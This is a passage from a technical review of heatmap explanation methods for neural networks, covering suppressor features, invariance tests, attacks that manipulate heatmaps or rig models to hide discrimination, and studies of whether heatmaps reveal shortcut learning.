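LIME fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs for altered copies of the input. Permutation importance shuffles one feature's values across the data and measures how much worse the predictions get. In one example data set, LRP and permutation importance gave much higher scores to the upper right corner, which contained only the disturbance, than to the lower left, which contained only the signal. In a second experiment, Wilming and colleagues removed the signal from the lower left corner. The classifiers then depended more on the suppressor pixels, and the heatmaps marked them even more often.

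This benchmark favours pattern methods by design. It counts a pixel as correct if the pixel is associated with the class, and the pattern measures each pixel's association with the model's output. The output of an almost perfect classifier closely tracks the class, so the pattern nearly reproduces the benchmark's correct answer. The result is good evidence that an LRP or LIME heatmap can't be read as showing where the class information is, but not that these methods misdescribe the classifier, which does use the upper right corner.

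PatternNet and PatternAttribution produced heatmaps for single images that closely matched their average heatmaps but barely resembled the images. Wilming and colleagues suggest that the statistics of the whole training set dominate the result. For a linear model, PatternNet gives the same scores for every input, just as sensitivity analysis does, so it explains little about any one prediction.

### Suppressors in nonlinear models

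PatternNet and PatternAttribution have also done poorly on nonlinear benchmarks with suppressors, according to Gjølbye and colleagues. Their alternative, PatternLocal, applies the pattern formula near a single input:

1. Fit a linear model to the network's behaviour around the input, for example with LIME.
2. Compute this linear model's output for the training examples, giving more weight to those near the input.
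3. Score each feature by its weighted covariance with that output, divided by the output's variance.

They use the linear model's output rather than the true labels because an explanation based on the labels would explain the task, not the network. A small constant in the denominator keeps the scores stable when there are few nearby examples.

They illustrate the method with three features, x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d. The class is positive if s₁ and s₂ have the same sign and negative otherwise. The best classifier takes the sign of

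(x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃) = s₁s₂

At s₁ = 2, s₂ = 1, the derivatives of this product are 1, 2 and 1, so the suppressor x₃ has the same derivative as x₁. If s₁, s₂ and d each have variance 1, the covariances of x₃ with the three features are 1, −1 and 1. Its covariance with the linear model is therefore 1 − 2 + 1 = 0, and the scores become proportional to 1, 2 and 0.

Gjølbye and colleagues claim that the suppressor x₃ gets a score of exactly zero for any weighting that depends only on distance from the input, but their calculation uses the covariances of the whole data set, which change when nearby examples get more weight. With Gaussian weights of width 1, x₃ scores about 29% as much as x₁. As the weighting narrows, the scores become proportional to the gradient again. PatternLocal can therefore reduce the false positive without removing it, and a more local explanation gives less protection against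 suppressors.

One test of PatternLocal used XAI-TRIS, a benchmark of 64 × 64 images in which the class depends on small block shapes hidden in noise. In half of the tasks the noise is smoothed, so neighbouring background pixels can help a network remove noise from the shapes. PatternLocal clearly beat the other methods when the class depended on a combination of two shapes. When the shapes could also move and rotate, it was still much better than the other explanation methods. But with smoothed noise it did no better than simple edge detectors, and sometimes worse, even though edge detectors don't use the network. The edge detectors lost this advantage on brain scans with artificial lesions that lack sharp outlines.

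Gjølbye and colleagues tuned every method against the correct masks on one part of the data and reported results on another, which is fairer than the tuning for CLEVR-XAI. In practice, users have no masks to tune with. PatternLocal also needs training examples similar to the input, with features that line up across examples. This requirement is reasonable for standardised medical scans but not for ordinary photographs.

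### Explaining the model or the data

Haufe and colleagues propose a general requirement that a feature receive a nonzero score only if it is statistically associated with the target, the quantity the model was trained to predict. They call this the statistical association property and argue that common uses of heatmaps depend on it. A doctor who sees a high score for age may conclude that age is linked to the disease. An auditor who sees a high score for sex in a hiring model may conclude that the model uses sex to predict job performance, when the model may only be using it to remove irrelevant differences from another feature.

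On this view, sensitivity analysis, LRP, Integrated Gradients and LIME all fail, because they give suppressors nonzero scores. Shapley values may fail too, depending on the value function. Removal tests don't reveal the problem, because removing x₂ from the example makes the predictions worse, so a heatmap that marks x₂ scores well.

The opposing view is that the model uses x₂, so a heatmap faithful to the model should show this. Setting x₂ to zero at the input (7, 5) changes the output from 2 to 7. If x₂ came from a sensor, an engineer would need to know that the prediction depended on it. Jacovi and Goldberg's definition of faithfulness supports this view. Haufe and colleagues also accept that a developer may want to know every feature a model uses in order to remove the others, but they object to treating a list of those features as information about the disease or the job.

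The two sides are testing explanations of different things. Editing the recorded value of x₂ changes the output, which is a fact about the model. If the disturbance itself changes, x₁ and x₂ change together and the output stays the same, which is a fact about the model and the data combined. Suppose the data also include a third feature, x₃ = s, which the model never reads:

| Feature | Weight in the model | Associated with s? | Pattern score |
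|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = s + d | 1 | Yes | 1 |
| x₂ = d | −1 | No | 0 |
| x₃ = s | 0 | Yes | 1 |

The pattern omits a feature that the model depends on and highlights one that it doesn't use. This is a serious error if the pattern is meant to explain the model, but the pattern correctly shows where the signal appears. Wilming and colleagues suggest keeping only features that pass both tests, which leaves x₁. That would prevent a doctor from mistaking a suppressor for a symptom, but it would hide the model's dependence on x₂ from an engineer.

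The association property also has a problem with nonlinear models. In the example used for PatternLocal, the class depends on whether s₁ and s₂ have the same sign. Neither x₁ nor x₂ alone gives any information about the class, so under the strict definition no feature could receive a nonzero score, although PatternLocal is supposed to mark x₁ and x₂. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that information can lie entirely in how features combine, and leave a definition for such cases to future work. The property is also only a minimum requirement, since a blank heatmap satisfies it.

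The same ambiguity affects CLEVR-XAI. The direction of the light varies between scenes, so a network might use the brightness of the grey surface to correct its estimate of an object's colour. The background would then be a suppressor. A heatmap that marked the background would be faithful to the network but would score lower on the benchmark.

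## Does the heatmap stay the same when the prediction does?

Researchers can test a heatmap without knowing the correct one by altering the data, the image or the network in a way that preserves the prediction, then checking whether the heatmap changes. This test assumes that the heatmap should stay the same whenever the prediction does, which is true for some alterations but not others.

### Adding 3 to every input

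The simplest alteration is to add a constant to the data and cancel it inside the network, as Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) proposed in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*. Suppose a model computes f = 2x and the input is x = 1. We add 3 to every input and change the bias from 0 to −6, so the model becomes 2x − 6. The input is now 4, and the output and derivative are both still 2, but gradient × input rises from 2 · 1 = 2 to 2 · 4 = 8.

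Kindermans and colleagues call this a failure because the shift only changes how the data are recorded, like converting temperatures from Celsius to kelvin. They propose input invariance, the requirement that a heatmap respond to a transformation of the input only if the model does. Implementation invariance doesn't cover this case, because 2x and 2x − 6 are different functions.

"The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods" tests whether heatmaps stay the same when the prediction does, using a network that recognised MNIST digits with 98.3% accuracy. One version of the network took pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and the other took values from −1 to 0, with first-layer biases adjusted to keep the predictions the same. Gradient × input assigns no relevance to pixels with value 0, so it leaves out the black background in the first version and the white strokes in the second. The paper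 also tests the effect of adding a checkerboard pattern to every image.

| Method | Same heatmap after the uniform shift? | Same heatmap after the checkerboard shift? |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | No | No |
| LRP with a zero root point | No | No |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | No | No |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline at the darkest value in the data | Yes | No |
| PatternAttribution | Yes | Yes |

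The gradient, guided backpropagation and PatternNet passed the uniform test, since the shift changes neither the weights nor the activations of the hidden neurons.

Arguably, the baseline should move with the data. If 0 represented "nothing present" before the shift, 3 does afterwards, and Integrated Gradients from 3 to 4 gives (4 − 3) · 2 = 2, as before. Similarly, if the checkerboard is also added to the baseline, every gradient along the path stays the same. The version in the fourth row failed because its baseline was a uniform image, which no longer represented "nothing present". LRP's box rule also gives the same heatmap after a shift if the user moves its pixel limits by the same amount.

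Heatmaps therefore fail the test when users keep an outdated baseline, or when the method, like gradient × input, has a baseline of zero built in. Kindermans and colleagues accept that suitable normalisation of the data would prevent many of these failures, but they doubt that users can always tell which reference point is right. To show the danger, they shifted the inputs by a hand-drawn image of a cat, and the cat then appeared in heatmaps that were supposed to explain the prediction for a digit. The cat is easy to see, but a similar distortion in audio or text could easily go unnoticed.

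### Altering the image

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, changed a network's heatmaps by altering only the input images, too slightly for a person to see. Their attack repeatedly adjusts the pixels in the direction that most changes the heatmap and accepts only images that keep the original label. They tested it on 512 ImageNet photographs with SqueezeNet, a small classifier. It worked against heatmaps made with the gradient, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients, although Integrated Gradients was the hardest to attack. In one photograph of a truck, they moved the highlights to a cloud above the truck.

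Even when Ghorbani and colleagues used random noise, raising or lowering each pixel's value by 8 (presumably on the usual scale of 0 to 255), fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000. This figure exaggerates the visible change, because the overlap can fall to zero if every high score merely shifts to a neighbouring pixel. They report that random noise, unlike their deliberate attacks, did not substantially alter the overall shape of the heatmaps.

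They attribute the fragility partly to the number of inputs. If a neuron's weight vector has length 1 and is spread evenly over d inputs, each weight has size 1/√d. Changing every input by ε in the worst direction then moves the neuron's sum by ε√d, which is about 55ε for a CIFAR-10 image and 388ε for a 224 × 224 colour photograph. CIFAR-10 heatmaps were indeed harder to attack. But a single neuron's derivatives all grow or shrink by the same factor, which leaves the heatmap's pattern unchanged. The pattern can change only if several neurons respond differently.

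In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019), Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues changed images to produce a false heatmap chosen in advance. Their attack minimises the distance between the changed image's heatmap and this target, plus a penalty for any change in the network's output. In one example, they altered a picture of a dog so that its heatmap matched that of a cat.

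The attack worked on all six methods tested: the gradient, gradient × input, Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation, LRP and PatternAttribution. The test used 100 images per method on VGG-16. Every predicted class stayed the same, and the median change in the output was around 0.001. LRP used the positive-only rule, with the box rule at the pixels. The positive-only rule had removed the jump in max(x₁, x₂), but it did not protect LRP from this attack.

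### Sharp bends and smoothing

Dombrowski and colleagues attribute the gradient's weakness to curvature. All inputs that give the same output form a surface, like a contour line on a map, and the gradient is always at right angles to it. An attack that keeps the output constant moves the input along this surface. Where the surface bends sharply, even a small move changes the gradient's direction greatly.

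For max(x₁, x₂), the contour at 1.01 has a right-angled corner at (1.01, 1.01). Following it from (1.01, 1) to (1, 1.01) covers a distance of 0.02 but turns the gradient by 90 degrees. Dombrowski and colleagues proved that the gradient, when scaled to length 1, changes by at most the contour's greatest curvature multiplied by the distance travelled along it.

ReLUs create corners, where the curvature has no limit. The softplus function, (1/β) · log(1 + exp(βz)), rounds off these corners and limits the curvature to at most β times a constant that depends on the weights. The proposed remedy, β-smoothing, replaces the ReLUs with softplus units (β around 1) only while drawing the heatmap. The table shows the effect at (1.01, 1) for a network that computes the maximum of x₁ and x₂ as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

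| Activation | Derivative for x₁ | Derivative for x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1 | 0 |
| Softplus, β = 100 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Softplus, β = 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Lowering β recovered the original heatmaps from manipulated images for every method tested. The smoothed heatmaps were also harder to attack directly. SmoothGrad gave similar protection but needed 10 to 50 passes through the network instead of one. The proof covers only the gradient, so the evidence for LRP is purely experimental.

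The drawback of smoothing is that the heatmap describes a different network from the one that made the prediction. For an input of 0, a softplus unit with β = 1 outputs 0.69 instead of the ReLU's 0. In the example, the smoothed heatmap is stable but no longer shows which input set the maximum.

### Altering the model

Someone who controls the model can change the heatmap without changing the image. Viering, Wang and colleagues (2019) did this to Grad-CAM on VGG-16 in *How to Manipulate CNNs to Make Them Lie*. They added a feature map to the last convolutional layer, filled it with large values in the shape of a chosen picture, and gave it large weights into the next layer. A bias in that layer subtracts the constant total that the new map adds, so the class scores don't change. But the new map dominates Grad-CAM's weighted sum because its values and gradient are large.

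| Version of VGG-16 | Grad-CAM heatmap | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 71.592% |
| Constant map | Flat | 71.594% |
| Fixed picture | A smiley face | 71.594% |
| Random branch | Meaningless, but different for every image | 71.592% |
| Backdoor | Ordinary, unless the image contains a certain sticker | 71.592% |

Apart from rounding errors, the second and third versions compute the same function as the original, so Grad-CAM fails implementation invariance. In the last two versions, the extra map varies with the image, so a constant bias can't cancel it. Viering and colleagues therefore passed the map through a sawtooth function that adds at most 0.01 to each class score but has a slope of 100. Srinivas and Fleuret's rapidly oscillating sine wave also combines small values with a steep slope.

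Grad-CAM did well in tests that randomized a network's weights, so doing well in those tests does not protect a method against a rigged model. Viering and colleagues admit that anyone who inspects the architecture could find their additions. They expect an attacker could hide a similar change among a network's redundant weights, but they did not try this.

*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev et al., 2020) showed that retraining a model can change its heatmaps while keeping its predictions on the data the same. Real data usually occupy a thin surface within the space of possible inputs. Training determines the function only on that surface, so the slopes that point away from it can be changed freely. If the surface has d dimensions and the input space has D, then for any target heatmap, a second model can match the first on all the data while its gradient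 heatmap, with suitably scaled scores, differs from the target by a mean squared error of at most d/D.

Their simplest example is a bank that scores loan applicants as 0.9 · gender + 0.1 · income, with gender coded as 1 for men and −1 for women. The bank adds a third feature, taxes, which always equal 0.4 · income. It can then add 1,000 · (0.4 · income − taxes) to the score without changing any decision, because the expression in brackets is zero for every real applicant. The table shows gradient × input for a man with an income of 1 (in rescaled units).

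| Model | Gender | Income | Taxes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| Rigged | 0.9 | 400.1 | −400 | 1 |

The rigged model discriminates exactly as much as the original, but gender now looks negligible.

For images, Anders and colleagues trained networks to copy a classifier's outputs while producing heatmaps in the shape of the number 42. The structural similarity between these heatmaps and the target was around 0.8, and accuracy changed by about 0.2 percent. A single manipulated network could produce misleading heatmaps for the gradient, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients methods at once.

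### What an auditor can still check

Anders and colleagues conclude that heatmaps should not be used as proof that a model's decision process is fair. An auditor who receives a model from its owner therefore learns little from a reassuring heatmap, but one that suggests unfairness is more useful as a lead because the owner has little reason to fake it.

The bank's discrimination is harder to hide from direct queries. Changing the applicant's gender from 1 to −1 lowers the score from 1 to −0.8 in both models and reverses the decision. The auditor can also look for rigging by submitting an unrealistic record. If taxes rise from 0.40 to 0.41 while income stays at 1, the original model's score doesn't change, but the rigged model's score falls from 1 to −9. Both checks require access to the model, and Viering and colleagues' sticker shows that a rigged model can behave normally on every case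 an auditor tries.

Anders and colleagues also propose removing the part of the heatmap that points away from the data. In the bank example, this gives both models the same scores, about 0.90 for gender, 0.09 for income and 0.03 for taxes. For photographs, the user has to estimate the surface on which the data lie. This took about 48 hours on four graphics processors for CIFAR-10, and they say that it takes a lot of computation and is challenging for ImageNet.

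### Whose fault is an unstable heatmap?

Ghorbani and colleagues attribute the instability they found to the fragility of the network, not to the heatmap methods. The gradient correctly gives the slope at both the original image and the altered one, and those slopes differ. This supports using sensitivity analysis to describe the effect of small changes, but not to explain why the network classified the image as "truck", since it gave both images that label.

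Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, argue that common measures of attribution robustness confuse the two kinds of failure. Such measures compare the heatmaps of inputs with similar pixels, even if the model's outputs for them differ. With one image, adding noise between −0.05 and 0.05 to each pixel changed the predicted class about half the time. They instead call x̃ similar to x if

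|F(x) − F(x̃)| ≤ δ and ‖x̃ − x‖ ≤ ρ

where F is the logit of the class predicted for x. Their measure, output similarity-based robustness (OSR), is the average distance between the heatmap of x and the heatmaps of such inputs, so lower is better. To find similar inputs, they train a separate image generator for each x.

Kiourti and colleagues compared a well-trained and a badly trained network on each of three data sets. The accuracies were 99.1% and 69.0% on MNIST, 83.9% and 56.9% on CIFAR-10, and 94.5% and 76.5% on chest X-rays. They report that OSR ranked the heatmap methods in the same order for both networks. An older measure, which compares an image with nearby training images of the same predicted class, ranked Integrated Gradients last on the well-trained CIFAR-10 network but fourth on the badly trained one.

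A constant ranking is weak evidence that OSR isolates the method's own faults. The formula doesn't correct for the scale of the scores, so halving every score in a heatmap would halve its OSR without changing the heatmap's pattern. The limit on the output is also loose. The generated images shown in the paper use δ = 5, and lowering a class's logit by 5 while the others stay fixed divides the odds of that class by about 148.

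Two inputs can also produce the same output through different features. For example, max(x₁, x₂) is 1.01 at both (1.01, 1) and (1, 1.01), but the output comes from x₁ at the first point and x₂ at the second, so an accurate heatmap should change. The methods that Dombrowski and colleagues attacked still fail under the new definition, because the altered images barely changed the output.

### Stable or responsive

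A heatmap that gives every pixel the same score is perfectly stable but useless. Kiourti and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in SmoothGrad, which was the second most robust method by their measure but had the lowest fidelity. They define fidelity as the correlation between the scores of removed features and the resulting drop in the output. They ask whether there is a trade-off between robustness and fidelity.

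Maess, Montavon and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis*, describe a related trade-off between stability and target sensitivity. For one image, they make a matrix whose columns are the heatmaps for the different classes, each scaled to add up to 1. The matrix's singular values measure how strongly it stretches vectors in different directions. Stability requires the largest singular value to be small, which prevents large positive and negative scores that cancel each other out. Target sensitivity requires the singular values to be large overall, which allows the heatmaps to differ between classes.

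In the earlier two-neuron example of LRP's positive-only rule, the matrix has singular values of 1 and 1/3 after one layer, and 1 and 1/27 after three. The second value scales the difference between the two classes, so target sensitivity shrinks with depth.

LRP's gamma rule lets the user move between the two properties. Maess and colleagues proved that the sum of the absolute scores is at most the sum of the absolute outputs multiplied, for every layer, by

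1 + 2c / (1 − c + γ)

where c is the largest ratio of negative to positive contributions at any neuron in the layer. With c = 0.5 in each of ten layers, the limit is 59,049 for γ = 0 but only about 165 for γ = 1. A very large γ brings the limit down to 1 but loses the class, as the positive-only rule does. Maess and colleagues therefore expect the best setting to lie in between.

This kind of stability concerns a single image and doesn't show whether a small change to that image would alter the heatmap. The positive-only rule has the best possible limit, yet Dombrowski and colleagues manipulated its heatmaps.

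*Evaluating Sensitivity Consistency of Explanations* (Tan, 2025) tests responsiveness directly by covering random parts of an image 5,000 times and recording how much the prediction and the heatmap change each time. It then checks whether the regions that most affect the prediction also most affect the heatmap. A second version removes groups of weights instead of covering image regions. In one picture of a deer, the regions that affected the heatmap and the prediction matched more closely for LRP than for any other method, but one picture can't establish a ranking.

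A correct heatmap may fail this test. In the linear model f = 3a + b − 2c, changing b from 4 to 0 lowers the output by 4 but leaves the derivatives at 3, 1 and −2. Sensitivity analysis would score worse on Tan's measure because of this, although the derivatives are correct before and after the change.

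## Can a heatmap reveal that a model relies on the wrong feature?

A heatmap that fails some of these tests can still be useful if it helps someone find a fault in the model. For example, the model may rely on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the task. Such a model can do well on test images from the same collection but fail on images from elsewhere. Researchers call this reliance on shortcuts Clever Hans behaviour, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its master's reactions.

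### A source tag on horse photographs

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers that both did very well on the PASCAL VOC 2007 photographs. One was a deep network. The other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises an image's local patterns in one long list of numbers. LRP can divide up the output of both. On a horse photograph, the deep network's heatmap marked the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector model's marked the lower left corner, which contained a tag naming the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and nobody had noticed this before.

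They then edited the images. Cutting out the tag significantly weakened the Fisher vector model's "horse" decision but barely changed the deep network's. Pasting a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector model's prediction from "car" to "horse". These edits prove that the Fisher vector model relied on the tag, but nobody had a reason to try them before seeing the heatmap.

LRP also helped explain how a network played a pinball video game. As training went on, the relevance in the heatmaps shifted from the flippers to a few high-scoring switches. When Lapuschkin and colleagues watched the games, they saw that the network never used the flippers and instead nudged the virtual table so that the ball rolled back and forth over a switch indefinitely.

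Examples like these show that a heatmap can lead people to a real fault, but not how often heatmaps miss faults or suggest ones that don't exist.

### Sorting the heatmaps of a whole class

Nobody can inspect thousands of heatmaps carefully, and a few good ones don't show that a model always avoids shortcuts. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore introduced spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which works in four steps:

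1. Compute an LRP heatmap for every image of a class.
2. Measure how similar each pair of heatmaps is.
3. Group similar heatmaps with spectral clustering, which uses the eigenvalues of a matrix built from the similarities. A large gap between successive eigenvalues suggests distinct groups.
4. Have a person look at each group and decide what strategy it represents.

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) gives a formula for the similarity between heatmaps hᵢ and hⱼ:

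sᵢⱼ = exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

Two heatmaps a distance of σ apart have a similarity of 0.61, and at 3σ their similarity is 0.01. The study tried the method on handwritten zeros, half coloured red and half white. The heatmaps formed two clear groups, one for zeros the model recognised by colour and one for zeros it recognised by shape.

SpRAy sorted the Fisher vector model's heatmaps for horse images into four groups: horses with riders, tags on portrait-format images, tags on landscape-format images, and hurdles with other riding equipment. The tags form two groups because their position differs between the two formats. The method evidently groups heatmaps by where the relevance falls, so a shortcut whose position varies between images might not form a group.

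SpRAy also exposed a shortcut in the deep network. The network accepts only square images, so the researchers had padded the borders of images that weren't square. For aeroplanes, the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output. Lapuschkin and colleagues had already inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand without noticing the shortcut. This is the best evidence here that heatmaps can reveal an unsuspected shortcut, although finding it also required clustering.

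### Models trained without labels

Shortcuts also occur in unsupervised learning, where a model learns from data without labels. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) examined models that flag unusual images and compared their heatmaps with annotations of the pixels that made each image unusual. Every model sometimes gave the right answer for the wrong reason, and the wrong reasons differed between models. An inaccurate heatmap could also cause a mismatch with the annotation, but combining several models reduced the mismatch and improved the results.

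*The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) uses explanation techniques based on LRP and reports that such faults are widespread. It claims to be the first to show this, although the 2020 paper had already done so for anomaly detection. The broader claim matters because many systems now build on the same unsupervised foundation model and may each inherit its shortcuts.

### A planted background

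Researchers need models with known shortcuts to test how reliably heatmaps detect them. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a network to distinguish birds from dogs after placing every bird against the sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The network then classified skies and forests with no animals in them with 97% accuracy, so it had learned to use the background.

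They tested 15 heatmap methods on 190 images, using structural similarity (SSIM) to compare each heatmap with a mask that covered only the background. The gradient scored 0.62, Integrated Gradients 0.70, and two versions of LRP 0.65 and 0.69, so sensitivity analysis and relevance methods did about equally well for this shortcut. Two variants of SmoothGrad, one that squares the averaged gradients and one that takes their variance, scored below 0.08.

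A more lenient comparison weighted the mask by the method's own heatmap of the empty background. All 15 methods then scored between 0.78 and 0.98, which Adebayo and colleagues take as evidence that heatmaps identify the shortcut. But this comparison partly measures how similar a method's heatmaps are to each other. The variance method scored 0.075 with the plain mask and 0.98, the highest score, with the weighted one.

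Heatmaps were much less useful for finding wrong labels. When the researchers flipped the labels of 10% of the training images, a mislabelled image's heatmap looked much like its heatmap from a network trained with the correct label (SSIM between 0.73 and 0.99).

In the same study, 54 people played the role of quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. They saw photographs, predictions and heatmaps, then rated how likely they were to recommend each model, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings.

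| Heatmap | Normal model | Model using the background | Model trained on wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 3 | 3 | 1 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people fail to identify defective models from heatmaps and rely mainly on the predictions. That fits the last column, where participants overwhelmingly cited wrong predictions as their reason. The conclusion seems too harsh for the background shortcut. The median fell by two points with two of the three methods, and with all three, most participants said the heatmap didn't highlight the part they expected, though some of them still recommended the model.

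### A hospital tag that nobody mentions

A tester who knows that backgrounds can be a problem will check them. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied what happens when the user doesn't suspect a problem. They trained models on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, and added one of three signals to the training images of one class: a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background.

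They counted a model as faulty if adding the signal to other images changed more than 85% of its predictions to that class, and as normal if every signal tested changed fewer than 10%. The table shows SSIM scores for the tag, where "match" means similarity to a mask covering only the tag.

| Data and method | Match, model uses tag | Match, model ignores tag | Similarity of the two models' heatmaps, no tag in image |
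|---|---|---|---|
| Hands, gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| Hands, SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| Hands, Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Hands, guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Dogs, gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Dogs, SmoothGrad | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.41 |
| Dogs, Integrated Gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.39 |
| Dogs, guided backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.64 |

The false alarms in the middle column are the most damaging result. On the dog photographs, the gradient matched the tag slightly better for the model that ignored it than for the model that used it. A user who saw the tag highlighted would have learned almost nothing about whether the model relied on it. Part of this may come from SSIM, which also gives a higher score to two pictures that are dark in the same places. Guided backpropagation matched the tag best for both models, as expected, since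 it partly redraws sharp edges.

The last column simulates a user who has only images without the tag. Adebayo and colleagues conclude from it that heatmaps don't reveal an unknown tag, because a faulty model's heatmaps would look normal. This conclusion fits poorly with their own scale, which describes SSIM between 0.2 and 0.4 as weak similarity. The gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients score between 0.32 and 0.42 on all three data sets, so the heatmaps of the two models look rather different, though this may only be because the networks learned different weights. A user with only one model couldn't make this comparison anyway.

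The conclusion is sound for a simpler reason. A heatmap scores the features of the image it is given, so it can't highlight a tag that isn't there. To discover an unknown shortcut, a user must first see an image that contains it. A fifth of the horse photographs carried a tag, so someone who looked at ten at random had an 89% chance of seeing at least one tag. If only 1% had carried a tag, the chance would have been about 10%.

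Visible signals are also easier to find than diffuse ones. None of the four methods reliably indicated that a model depended on the background blur, even when the researchers knew about it. A heatmap might mark the background correctly without showing that its sharpness was what mattered.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more hopeful, suggesting in its subtitle that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts. It too compares explanations from models with and without the shortcut, so a good score shows that the explanations differ. A person would still have to notice and interpret the difference.

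### What 200 people concluded

The 2022 study tested people directly, with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Some learned in advance that the models might use shortcuts, while the others did not. Each saw one of four things:

- SmoothGrad heatmaps.
- Scores from TCAV, which measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user defines with example images.
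- The training images with the most influence on a prediction.
- The predictions alone.

The median recommendations, again from 1 to 5, were as follows.

| Participants saw | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
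| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that TCAV was the only explanation that led participants to reject the faulty model, and that it did so only when they were given a warning. This is the strongest evidence against relying on heatmaps to find shortcuts, because the study measured what people decided rather than what a heatmap contains.

But rejection is a demanding standard. People who saw SmoothGrad heatmaps without a warning gave the faulty model a median rating of 3, compared with 4 from those who saw only predictions, a statistically significant difference. The SmoothGrad group still gave the normal model a 4, so the heatmaps seem to have made people slightly more doubtful of the faulty model in particular. A warning didn't lower the faulty model's rating any further, which is surprising if the main obstacle is not knowing what to look for.

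Adebayo and colleagues didn't test LRP, but they mention an experiment by Alqaraawi and others in which LRP heatmaps improved people's understanding of an image classifier but gave them only limited help in predicting its output for new images. They also cite a large study by Nguyen and others in which heatmaps were no more effective than showing people the most similar training images.

### What the impossibility theorem rules out

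Poor results in a user study might be the participants' fault. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, showed that some conclusions don't follow from the scores even for an ideal reader. Their theorem has three main conditions:

- The method is complete, so the scores add up to the output minus the average output at the baseline.
- The method is linear in a particular sense. If the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model.
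- The class of possible models is rich. It must include models that behave in any way the user wants to test near the input and continue in straight pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition.

The baseline must also lie at least partly outside the range of changes the user is asking about. Integrated Gradients and SHAP are both complete and linear.

Suppose a model f has a single feature, with an input of 1 and a baseline of 0. Completeness then requires the feature's score to be f(1) − f(0), whatever the function does between 0 and 1. The table shows four models made of straight lines between the listed points.

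| Model | f(0) | f(0.9) | f(1) | f(1.1) | Complete score | Derivative at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1.1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | −1 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 | 0 | 1 |

If the feature is an applicant's income and the output is a loan score, a small rise in income raises the loan score under A, lowers it under B and doesn't change it under C, yet income's attribution is 1 in all three models. Model D behaves exactly like A near the input, but its attribution is 0. So a positive attribution doesn't imply that increasing the feature would raise the output, and a zero attribution doesn't imply that the feature has no effect. The example extends to models with many features because, by linearity, adding separate functions of the other features doesn't change this feature's attribution.

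The theorem states this as a limit on any test that uses only the scores. Suppose a user has to decide between two kinds of behaviour near the input. Let p₀ be the lowest probability of a correct answer for any model with one behaviour, and p₁ the lowest for any model with the other. Then

p₀ + p₁ ≤ 1

A coin flip achieves 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. In this worst-case sense, no way of interpreting scores from a complete and linear method can guarantee better results than guessing.

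The theorem limits what users can infer from attribution methods that satisfy completeness and linearity, as Integrated Gradients and SHAP do. Later summaries have changed its meaning. Sarpong and Commey describe it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) says the theorem's paper gives only negative results, but that paper also describes a procedure that works.

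### Worst cases and ordinary networks

A worst-case theorem doesn't show that scores mislead in ordinary use, since models like B might rarely arise from training. Bilodeau and colleagues give two kinds of evidence about ordinary use. First, they proved a result for the simple models f = axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a normal distribution. With a suitable baseline, the sign of a complete and linear score disagrees with the sign of the slope at x = 1 between 25% and 50% of the time.

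They also trained ten networks on each of eight data sets, five of tables and three of images. They then moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the scores predicted the effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing in almost every experiment. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tables. On images, every method performed about as well as guessing.

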